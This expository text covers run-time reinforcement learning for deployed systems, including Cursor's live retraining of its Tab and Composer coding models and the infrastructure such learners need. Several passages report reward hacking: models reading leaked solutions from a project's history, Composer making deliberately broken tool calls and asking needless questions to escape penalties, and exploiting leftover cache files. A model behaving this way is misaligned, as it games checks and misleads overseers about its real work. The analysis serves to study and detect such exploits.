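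### Just-in-time reinforcement learning

Just-in-time RL also keeps the weights fixed, but here the policy really does learn. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a language model a memory of earlier situations, the actions it took and the returns that followed. After each attempt at a task, another language model reviews what happened and assigns a reward to every step. When a similar situation comes up, the system retrieves the relevant memories and calculates

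advantage of an action = average return after that action − average return over all the retrieved memories

new logit = old logit + β × advantage

where β controls how much the memories count.

In one of their examples, a model has to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model gives "Catalog" a logit of 0.90 and "Marketing" a logit of 0.70, but the reviews are under "Marketing". Suppose the memory contains eight similar cases. The model clicked "Catalog" in five of them, with an average return of 0.2, and "Marketing" in three, with an average return of 1.0. The overall average is 0.5, so the advantage is −0.3 for "Catalog" and +0.5 for "Marketing". With β = 1, the logits become 0.60 and 1.20. If these are the only two options, the probability of "Marketing" rises from 45% to 65%.

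Li and colleagues prove that adding the advantages this way gives the best trade-off between raising the expected advantage and staying close to the original model. The method also explores by sometimes giving an untried action an optimistic value, with a bonus that shrinks as similar memories accumulate.

This is run-time RL, because rewards from the system's earlier choices change its next one. The policy can therefore change even though the weights are frozen. The system learns through its memory, much as DiDi's system learned through its table of location values.

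Li and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, with Gemini-2.5-flash as the underlying model. By the fifth attempt at each task, it succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% without learning. Repeating the same task is an easy test of memory, though. When the system could use only memories from other tasks, the gain on the first website in the table was still large, but on the second it almost disappeared:

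| Website | Without learning | With memories from other tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Shop administration | 37.0% | 48.4% |
| GitLab (software projects) | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Maps | 31.2% | 35.8% |
| Reddit | 36.4% | 55.0% |
| Shopping | 23.4% | 37.0% |

Having the memories seems to matter more than how the system applies them. On the administration site, average success over five attempts was 39.5% without learning, 48.4% when the system added the memories to the prompt, and 52.3% when it used them to change the logits.

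The experiments cost $290, compared with $200 for the same model without learning and about $9,900 to train WebRL by updating its weights. The new method also had a higher success rate than WebRL, 60% to 46%, but the two used different underlying models, so the difference may not be due to the learning method alone.

The method can choose only among actions that the frozen model proposes, and it will learn the wrong lesson if the reviewing model credits the wrong step. In a real service, the memory might also store private information. Li and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks, so it is unclear how it would perform with real users.

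### Training on the problem being solved

Test-time RL updates a model's weights while it works on new questions. No answers are supplied for these questions, so *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on a majority vote. It samples 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct and uses GRPO to train on 32 of the samples. With this method, the score of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of competition problems but fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on a set of graduate-level science questions.

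This can go wrong, as with the four answers about 360. The most common answer is 18, so both answers of 18 get an advantage of +1, while 24 and 12 get −1. Training then makes the correct answer less likely, and 18 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer can permanently take over this way.

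Adding more samples to a vote helps only if the model's most likely answer is correct. Even then, the vote can go wrong by chance. If the model gives the correct answer, 24, with probability 0.40 and a wrong answer, 18, with probability 0.35, then 18 will beat 24 in about 30% of votes with 64 samples.

A reliable checker avoids this problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one difficult problem, such as making a piece of code run faster. The reward can be one divided by the running time. TTT-Discover set new records on almost all the problems its developers tried. According to *HarnessTTT* (2026), it used 25,600 attempts per problem, in 50 rounds of 512. To reduce computation, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests changes, not the much larger one that writes the solutions.

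These methods learn during use, from the results of their own attempts, but they don't put users at risk because all the failures happen in a test environment and the user receives only the best result. This resembles Sophy's training, except that it starts when someone brings a problem. The methods suit a valuable problem with an exact checker, but 25,600 attempts would be far too many for a routine question.

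### Training for long sessions without resets

Before freezing a model, a developer can also train it to make good use of its experience. Coding and personal assistants now work through many tasks in one session, keeping their conversation, notes and files from one task to the next. In *No Reset*, a study from Meta, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested how working this way affects models and then trained one to handle it better.

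Researchers gave models up to 40 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, or up to 20 personal-assistant tasks, in a single session and compared the results with the same tasks in fresh sessions. Average success barely changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but fell by 5.9 percentage points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. All three models wrote and explored less in the long sessions.

Some of this was useful, because the models didn't need to study the same code again. But they also reused their mistakes. One wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and it was reused in later tasks without a check for more. Across the study, runs whose scripts had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked for missing records.

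In a pilot run with a faulty setup, the models found that they could look up the official solutions in the project's hidden history. By the third task they were scoring 100%. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery. Tests on isolated tasks can therefore miss serious problems even when the deployed model has the same weights as the tested one.

The training method, Seq-RL, starts with a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, including earlier successes and failures. The model then attempts six more tasks in a row, and training updates its weights using a method similar to GRPO. Each task's reward also depends on the tasks that follow:

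reward = 0.85 × result of this task + 0.15 × average result of the later tasks

A successful task earns a reward of 1 if the later tasks also succeed, but 0.85 if it leaves behind a bad script that makes them all fail. This resembles how the dispatch systems at DiDi and Lyft valued a trip partly by where it left the driver, although basing part of the reward on later tasks added only a small gain here.

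The team trained Muse Glimmer-30B on personal-assistant tasks and then tested it on programming, which this training had not covered:

| Training | Success in fresh sessions | Success in one long session |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| RL on single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| RL on single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| RL on six tasks in a row, without a long history | 47.6% | 36.9% |
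| Seq-RL (long history and six tasks) | 48.0% | 42.0% |

RL on single tasks did not improve performance in long sessions. Most of the improvement came from training with a long history, and the difference between 41.3% and 42.0% is well within the margin of error. Training on several tasks in a row (Seq-RL) had a clearer effect on token use. After a long history, Seq-RL used 21–41% fewer output tokens than RL on single tasks. It also ran more tests on its code in long sessions than the original model did.

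This approach keeps the main advantages of a frozen model for developers. Exploration happens before release, and every user gets the same weights. But Froger and colleagues trained only one model and didn't compare it with one that learns in service. The approach also can't use what an assistant discovers in one user's session to help other users, whereas Oralytics pools data from all its participants.

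## Cursor's coding models, retrained from live use every few hours

Continually retraining a model's shared weights on all users' reactions lets every user benefit from what the model learns with one of them. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes this approach for Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In March 2026, the company reported using the same approach for Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed the editor Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

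### When Tab should stay silent

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and keep typing. Sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information for even an excellent model to predict what the programmer will do next. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so in those cases the model should show nothing.

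A separate filter could hide the weak suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, which used a simple statistical model with 11 inputs to score each suggestion and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead used a policy gradient to train Tab itself to make fewer poor suggestions. In simplified form, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

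0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Designers can set any other threshold t by using rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one.

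The penalty for rejection is essential. If an accepted suggestion earned 1 and everything else earned 0, Tab would learn to suggest something at every keystroke. Using the acceptance rate itself as the reward would cause the opposite problem, because Tab could raise the rate by suggesting only near-certainties, such as closing brackets. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of whether jumping to another part of the code could lead to more suggestions.)

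The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and both models handled the same requests, users accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor didn't publish the original acceptance rate, but suppose it was 30%:

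| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30.3 |
| Rejected | 70 | 48.7 |
| Total reward | 5.0 | 10.6 |

The total reward doubles, although programmers accept about as many suggestions as before.

When Tab shows nothing, the reward is zero and Cursor doesn't find out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If Tab almost stops making suggestions in some situation, it will get little evidence that it should start again, like the greedy reminder app that never sent a reminder. The randomness in the model's output provides some exploration, but less as silence becomes more likely.

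### Why Tab needs fresh data

The plain policy gradient works only with on-policy data. YouTube dealt with old data by weighting it, whereas Cursor releases each new version quickly and collects new data from it. In 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At its average traffic, Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

A smaller company would find this hard to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with open software. The developers modified a code editor to report whether users accepted each suggestion within ten seconds. They couldn't use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same request, because a live user sees only one, so they chose PPO, a related method that also limits the size of each update.

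But RLinf didn't have enough users, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. The average score of a small coding model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model about 20 times its size. This shows that the training method can work with one answer per request, but the experiment didn't test whether programmers' reactions are a good enough reward, which is more doubtful.

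### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor first trains it with RL in simulated programming environments, which have two problems that training on live use avoids. The simulations can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The model can also sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and then behaves differently, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview.

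Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. A training step uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
3. Cursor tests the new version on a set of benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, the company releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

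Live RL only works on a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one for long enough to train it. It also gets less information from each task than simulation does. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt a task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A live request produces one attempt, and if the user is unhappy with it, the model may have done badly or the task may have been unusually hard. Cursor therefore needs large batches to average out the noise.

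### What the live tests measured

Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5 in the editor's Auto setting, where Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give sample sizes, confidence intervals or the length of the tests, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Chance is probably not the main concern, though. If 60% of edits originally remained and the increase is relative, the new figure is 61.4%, and a test with about 10,000 independent edits in each group could detect the change. Edits by the same person aren't independent, so the test would need more than that, but Cursor has many users.

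It matters more whether these measures show that the model improved. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits, so the first result may partly reflect what the training was designed to increase. An edit can also remain in the code because nobody has noticed that it doesn't work, and a user may give up without complaining. A count of bugs found a month later would be more independent evidence.

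It is also unclear which model the comparison group received. If the group received Composer 1.5 as it stood before live training, Cursor compared its updated model with a frozen one, a comparison missing from the tests of Facebook's notifications and the BCOOLER cooling controller. The results would then support training on live reactions, but they wouldn't show that the training has to continue, because a single round might have produced most of the gain.

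### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Tool calls are the instructions Composer issues to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid one.

To see the incentive, suppose that a successful task earns +1 and a failed one earns −1. These rewards and the chances of success below are invented.

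| | Average reward for a real attempt | Broken call, example discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, 90% chance of success | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard task, 20% chance of success | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On the hard task, a broken call was better than an honest attempt because it escaped every penalty. The model could learn to make broken calls even though training discarded those examples. The probabilities of all its possible actions must add up to 1, so when training made real attempts at hard tasks less likely, other actions, including broken calls, became more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but this process doesn't require intention.

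Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which makes a real attempt the better choice even on the hard task. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor noticed the problem.

The second exploit was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often useful. Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring questions however rarely the model edited. The company doesn't describe the flaw that caused this in detail. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring data and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

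Tab's reward is also zero when it suggests nothing, which works well because a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the programmer. A needless question from Composer is more disruptive, since the programmer has to read it, answer it and wait for work that could already have been finished.

### Do live users make exploits easier to catch?

Cursor argues that reward exploits are a bigger risk in live training but are also harder for a model to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Live users object because they want their code to work, and the company learns what to fix from each failed trick. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly measures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model.

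That last point is true, but both exploits happened because the reward did not measure what users wanted. According to the account of the second exploit, it was also found through monitoring, not complaints. A user who is asked one unnecessary question will probably answer it. The problem becomes obvious only when someone plots the editing rate across many users, and engineers could plot the same rate in simulation if their simulated users answered questions realistically.

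Developers can also catch cheating in simulation without live users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out the missing function's signature from it. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found these exploits with AI monitoring tools before they could affect anyone's work.

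Live reactions are most useful when people can see what went wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) used simulated users and fine-tuned small language models every night on attempts that appeared to have succeeded. This training was mostly imitation rather than RL like Cursor's, but it relied on the same kind of evidence.

In an online shopping test, one version of the system counted polite remarks from disappointed users as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. A more careful version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but by day 60 this version did no better than a model that judged its own work.

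The results were worse in a customer-service test, where the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that the customers had thanked it for. Interpreting reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the customers didn't know the task had failed.

Programmers can judge the output better than those customers could, since they can run the code and read it. Cursor also has a much larger model and far more users, and it runs a set of tests before each release. But a programmer may not notice a security flaw for months, and by then the reward for the edit will have shaped many later versions of the model.

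Cursor's claim is therefore plausible for obvious failures, such as code that crashes immediately, but weak for hidden ones. Even obvious failures reach users before anyone repairs the reward. With a five-hour cycle, an exploit that takes two days to notice could last through nine or ten releases. RLinf suggests trying such a system first on users who volunteered for experimental models. This would reduce the harm, although volunteers may react differently from other users.

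### What faster updates would gain

Cursor updates both Tab and Composer in batches, although it calls its method "real-time RL". Each request goes to a model with frozen weights, so a programmer's reaction doesn't change the model until the next release. Cursor also tests Composer before each release, which makes the process more like Facebook's daily retraining than DiDi's live table of location values.

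Faster updates would keep the training data closer to the current model's behaviour and allow more training steps per day. But a one-hour cycle would collect only a fifth as much data per update as a five-hour one, making the average reward about 2.2 (√5) times as noisy. Cursor would also have less time to test each version.

The gain from reacting to change is probably small too, because programming languages and most code libraries change much more slowly than Yahoo's pool of news articles did. Faster updates also wouldn't do much to adapt Composer to one person's habits, because all users share the same weights. Notes saved between conversations can adapt it to a person without any training.

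In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's infrastructure, says they send only the changes to the weights, which can be about 20 times smaller than the whole one-terabyte model. This usually takes under a minute, and loading the new weights adds a pause of perhaps 30 seconds, so moving the weights isn't the main obstacle. Cassano says Cursor is shortening the cycle to make training more stable while it finds the right settings, but expects to lengthen it again as Composer takes on longer tasks.

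### What longer tasks do to the feedback

In March 2026, users usually reacted to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

A short retraining cycle works poorly for long tasks. If an agent works for six hours and Cursor releases a new version of the model every five, at least one new version will appear before the user can judge the work. Cursor would then have to wait for the result before updating, or train on data from an older version and correct for the difference.

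Credit assignment also becomes harder. Tab makes one suggestion and gets one response, but a long task may involve hundreds of tool calls and get only one response at the end. If the user rejects the result, the mistake could have happened at any step.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with added feedback at the point of a mistake. For example, the model may call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message, and still finish the task. The final reward would barely reflect the error, so Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

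This method needs someone or something to identify the mistake and write a useful hint. Cursor used it for tool errors, coding style and communication, but doesn't mention using it on live sessions.

### Work published since March 2026

Cursor has published little about live training since the March report. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training followed by large-scale RL on realistic coding problems. According to the May announcement of Composer 2.5, that model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Neither that announcement nor later ones mention the five-hour cycle.

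User data still goes into training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, published in July, reports training on trillions of tokens of the company's data, including records of how programmers work with AI agents. But as far as the announcement describes it, the RL took place in constructed environments. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Cursor's announcement of a later model, describes a longer RL run with more emphasis on problems that take many hours. It is unclear whether the live cycle continues for Composer 2.5, which remained on offer after Grok 4.5 came out, or whether it has ever applied to the Grok models.

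Other researchers have tried to learn more from each interaction than a single number, with methods that don't need a numerical reward from users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the message a user sends after an answer, such as a complaint that it ignored an instruction. The method compares the model's original answer with how the model would have responded had it seen that message, and trains it toward the second response. Training this way on logs of real conversations improved instruction-following. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a repeated cycle that extracts lessons from text such as error messages, trains them into the weights and releases the improved model to collect more text.

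Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has tested a similar idea in a working product. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers eventually left in place after seeing its suggestions. This is supervised learning, not RL. The final code shows what the programmer wanted instead of a rejected suggestion, which the rejection alone does not.

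Among Tencent's own programmers, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, while the team kept improving how it selected and cleaned the data. Among outside users, the rate was 37.6% with the new model and 25.0% with the old one. The model's share of all code written rose less, from 36.1% to 40.6%. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, and the product handled roughly 2.7 million requests a day from Tencent's programmers, less than 1% of Tab's traffic. Learning from corrections may therefore be a practical alternative for companies with too few users for live RL, at least for code completion.

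Some of Echo's training examples taught the model when to suggest nothing, and too many of them made it overcautious, a problem similar to Composer's drift towards inaction. With 50,000 examples, the best ratio was one example with no suggestion for every ten with code. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround and not a good solution. They follow most edits for minutes or hours, and haven't yet worked out how to decide which suggestion deserves credit when the work takes days or weeks.

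## What run-time learning costs to build and operate

Cursor could retrain Composer every few hours because it already had software to record users' reactions, test each version and replace the old one. A frozen model needs much less of this software. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, which Microsoft built so that teams using contextual bandits wouldn't have to write such software from scratch. Its largest user was the news site MSN, where it chose the article for the most prominent slot.

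A run-time learner needs eight parts, most of which have nothing to do with the learning algorithm:

| Part | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity log | Records the situation, the action and its probability at the moment of choice | Engineers can't correct for the actions the old policy favoured |
| Reward join | Matches late rewards to the actions that earned them | The wrong action gets the credit |
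| Exploration | Tries actions that don't look best | Mistaken low estimates never improve |
| Off-policy evaluation | Estimates a new policy's results from the log | Every new idea needs a live test |
| Separate computing for the learner | Updates the policy without delaying decisions | Users wait, or a machine gets its instructions too late |
| Release and rollback | Puts new versions into service and restores old ones | The policy goes stale, or a bad update stays in use |
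| Monitoring | Tracks inputs, results and rewards | The system goes on learning from a fault |
| Fallback | Supplies a trusted action when the policy can't | An outage leaves the product with no decision at all |

### Logging decisions and joining rewards

Every time the Decision Service chooses an article, it records the reader's details, the article, the probability of choosing it and an ID. If the reader clicks, the browser sends back the ID, and the service uses it to match the click to the decision.

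At MSN, the service waits ten minutes before passing any decision to the learner, even if a click arrives at once. Readers might click on a gossip headline within seconds but take several minutes to get to a long report. Without the fixed wait, the learner would receive the gossip story's successes first and overrate it for a while. A longer wait would delay learning, while a shorter one would count late clicks as failures.

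Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from faults they had met in practice. They put one fault at a time into the training portion of a day of MSN data, then compared the policy's predicted performance with its performance on test data. With correct data, the two figures were within 5% of each other.

| Fault | Factor by which the two figures differed |
|---|---|
| Clicks on two popular articles reach the learner early | 1.3 |
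| Editors override 10% of choices, and the log pairs their article with the algorithm's probability | 3.0 |
| The training data mark which article the system chose | 8.7 |
| Browsing history changes between decision and training in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Readers' demographic details are available in training but not when the system chooses | 2.4 |

The largest error comes from a seemingly harmless mark in the learner's data that shows which article was chosen. Only the chosen article can get a click, so the learner learns to treat the mark as a very good predictor of clicks. But the mark doesn't exist until after the choice, so it can't help the system choose an article.

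Any of these faults can occur without an error message. The site keeps serving pages, and the estimates may look excellent. The Decision Service makes such problems traceable by generating its random numbers from the identification number and storing the policy version behind each decision, so engineers can replay a live run exactly. At MSN, this helped them trace one poor model to a bug that had reset its prediction range to values that didn't fit the rewards.

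### Keeping learning out of the way of decisions

A simple bandit needs little extra computing. Agarwal and colleagues measured an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, and the service raised processor use per request on MSN's web servers by 4.9%. The learner ran on a separate machine, where one processor core could handle about 2,000 events a second.

Physical equipment has stricter limits. MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy* explains that an ordinary desktop computer responds too unpredictably to control fast machinery, while a typical controller board lacks the memory and power to run the learning algorithm. The policy therefore stays on the board, while the desktop trains it and periodically sends back new parameters. DiDi similarly separates two-second matching from ten-second updates, and in both cases the policy acts on slightly old parameters.

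### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Propensities allow engineers to estimate how a new policy would have performed without running it. For N logged decisions, the importance-weighted estimate is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (match × r/p)

where r is the reward, p is the propensity, and match is 1 if the new policy would have taken the logged action and 0 if not.

To see why this works, take one situation and the action the new policy would choose there. The old policy takes that action with probability p, in which case the term is r/p. Otherwise the term is 0. Its average is therefore

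p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r

which is what the new policy would have earned. If p is zero, as with the missing Sunday reminders in the first section, the formula has nothing to work with.

The first section's reminder app had a policy that sent reminders with probability 0.9 on dry evenings and 0.2 on wet ones. Suppose its designers want to know how often the user would walk if the app always sent one, and they have five logged evenings:

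| Evening | Weather | Action | Propensity | Walk | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Send | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | Dry | Send | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Wet | Silent | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Dry | Send | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | Wet | Send | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |

The contributions add up to 7.22, so the estimate is 7.22/5 = 1.44 walks per evening, which is impossible. Evening 5 accounts for 69% of the total because the app rarely sends reminders in the rain, so this one counts as five wet evenings. If the user had stayed at home that night, the estimate would have been 0.44.

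The estimate is correct on average over many such logs, but an estimate from one small log can be badly wrong. Engineers can cap the weights, as YouTube did, or divide by the sum of the matching weights instead of by N, which gives 7.22/8.33 = 0.87 here. Both remedies introduce some bias. A low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² where w = 1/p, is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. It is 2.4 for the four matching evenings, so they carry about as much information as 2.4 equally weighted ones.

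With plenty of data, the method saves many live tests, because a single log can be used to evaluate any number of policies. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that evaluating a billion policies would need only as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests. At the media site Complex, they used logs from a simple exploration rule to find a better rule, learning rate and set of inputs without further live experiments.

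The estimate's accuracy depends on the smallest propensity, which is the lowest probability the system gives to any action. MSN explored on 33% of decisions, so with 30 articles to choose from, some would have about a 1.1% chance of being chosen and a weight of about 90, the inverse of that probability.

### When the log misses the states that matter

Sequential problems are much harder to evaluate this way, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If the old app decided by coin toss every evening, only one in 1,024 ten-evening sequences would match a given plan, and that one would get a weight of 1,024.

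Rawat tested how badly ranking policies from logged data can fail, using 500 logged sequences from a simulated shop to rank six pricing policies. The shop offers each of 40 customers in turn one of six discounts, from zero to 25%. Customers compare the offer with the average of past discounts, so frequent promotions make later ones less effective. The best policy was never to offer a discount.

The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true values, averaged over ten runs. A correlation of 1 means the estimates are in the right order, and 0 means their order is unrelated to the true one. Fitted Q trains a neural network to predict each policy's total reward.

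| Log | Fitted Q | Importance weighting | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts chosen at random | −0.04 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| The shop's existing rule, with some exploration | −0.33 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| A mixture of seven past policies | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

Every action appears often in the log of random discounts, but the discounts average 12.5%, so customers in that log come to expect them. Under the best policy, customers expect almost no discount, and in 75% of the states it visits, the expected discount is lower than in nearly all of the random log. The network's predictions for those states were therefore extrapolations. Importance weighting also failed, because the 500 random sequences had an effective sample size of about 1.5 for the best policy.

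Choosing a policy by fitted Q lost an average of 0.21 units of reward with the random log and 0.04 with the mixture, when the best and worst policies differed by 0.34. The mixture made the task easier because it included noisy versions of four of the six candidates, including the best, so the shop had already tried something close to the best policy. Still, randomising single decisions isn't enough in a sequential problem, and a company learns more by running different policies long enough for customers to adjust to each.

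### Releasing, monitoring and rolling back

MSN deployed a new version of its policy every five minutes. To check what would happen without these updates, Agarwal and colleagues compared a policy trained on one day's data with freshly trained ones. It achieved 73% of their click rate the next day and 46% the day after. This decline is steep, though the comparison may overstate it because each fresh policy was trained on data from the same day it was tested on.

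Frequent updates also let faults into the policy quickly. If a sensor fails, a frozen model makes poor decisions only until the sensor is repaired, but a model that learns at run time also learns from the bad data, and its policy is still distorted after the repair. After its ten evenings, the reminder app had counts of (6, 2) for sending and (3, 3) for silence. If the step counter then broke and the app recorded four more reminders as failures, the counts for sending would become (6, 6), and the app would no longer estimate that sending works better than silence.

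Rolling back the policy isn't enough when the reward is broken. The Decision Service recovers from a crash by loading the last saved version and replaying the events since then, which can go back up to seven days. With a broken reward, the replay would make the learner take in the same false failures again, so engineers have to find and remove the bad records first.

The service could also use importance weighting to compare the current policy with a safe one within about ten seconds of each event. In principle, it could then restore the safe policy automatically. At the time of the paper, several teams planned to add alerts based on these comparisons, but none had done so in production.

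A reward can stop measuring what a company wants, as Cursor found when Composer began asking too many questions. Click rates alone wouldn't reveal this, so MSN also tracked how often people visited and how long they stayed, and neither fell.

When no learned policy is available, the system uses a fallback. The Decision Service uses the customer's chosen default until the first policy arrives, and BCOOLER similarly returned control to the old cooling rules.

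### Why a single test is not enough

Test results for one version of a policy apply only to that version. With 288 versions a day, engineers can't examine each one by hand, so they have to test the learning procedure, set limits that every version must obey, and automate pre-release checks.

Medical regulation makes this problem harder, because regulators normally authorise a device as the manufacturer tested it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now accepts predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the agency can authorise planned changes as part of the original application, so the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new one for each change. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

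A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

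For example, the plan for an app that warns people with diabetes of low blood sugar might allow weekly changes to the alarm threshold within a stated range, provided that each new version detects at least 95% of a fixed set of past episodes. Similarly, the Oralytics team fixed its learning procedure before the trial. An app that updated after every reading would need to run those checks automatically, but a fixed test set could still miss a decline in performance among patients unlike those in it.

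Adding a new kind of sensor would probably fall outside such a plan. Run-time learning can't handle that change by itself either, so a learning system still needs engineers after launch. Gazi and colleagues describe real-world RL as a repeated cycle in which a system learns in service, then people analyse the data, redesign the system and redeploy it.

Regulators are still developing the rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports an international effort to harmonise such plans for software. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

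### When a small gain pays for itself

Suppose a company explores on 10% of its traffic for two weeks and performance there falls by 0.5%, as it did in Meta's bidding experiment. The resulting policy raises performance by a lasting 0.17% on all traffic. The time needed to recover the cost of exploring is

(0.10 × 0.5% × 2 weeks) / 0.17% = 0.6 weeks

or about four days. If the company explored on all its traffic, it would take about six weeks.

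Engineering costs, however, depend little on the size of the company. The table compares a large company with one a thousand times smaller, assuming the same percentage gain for both. All the dollar figures are invented.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of the decisions | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Yearly gain of 0.17% | $17 million | $17,000 |
| Cost of exploring for two weeks | $190,000 | $190 |
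| Cost of building the system | $2 million | $2 million |
| Yearly cost of running it | $1 million | $1 million |
| Result after one year | gain of $13.8 million | loss of $3.0 million |

The large firm recovers its costs in about seven weeks, but the small firm never does and would need a gain of 10% just to cover the running costs. Gains that large do occur where the existing rule is weak. In a two-week test on one part of MSN's front page, the Decision Service got over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering.

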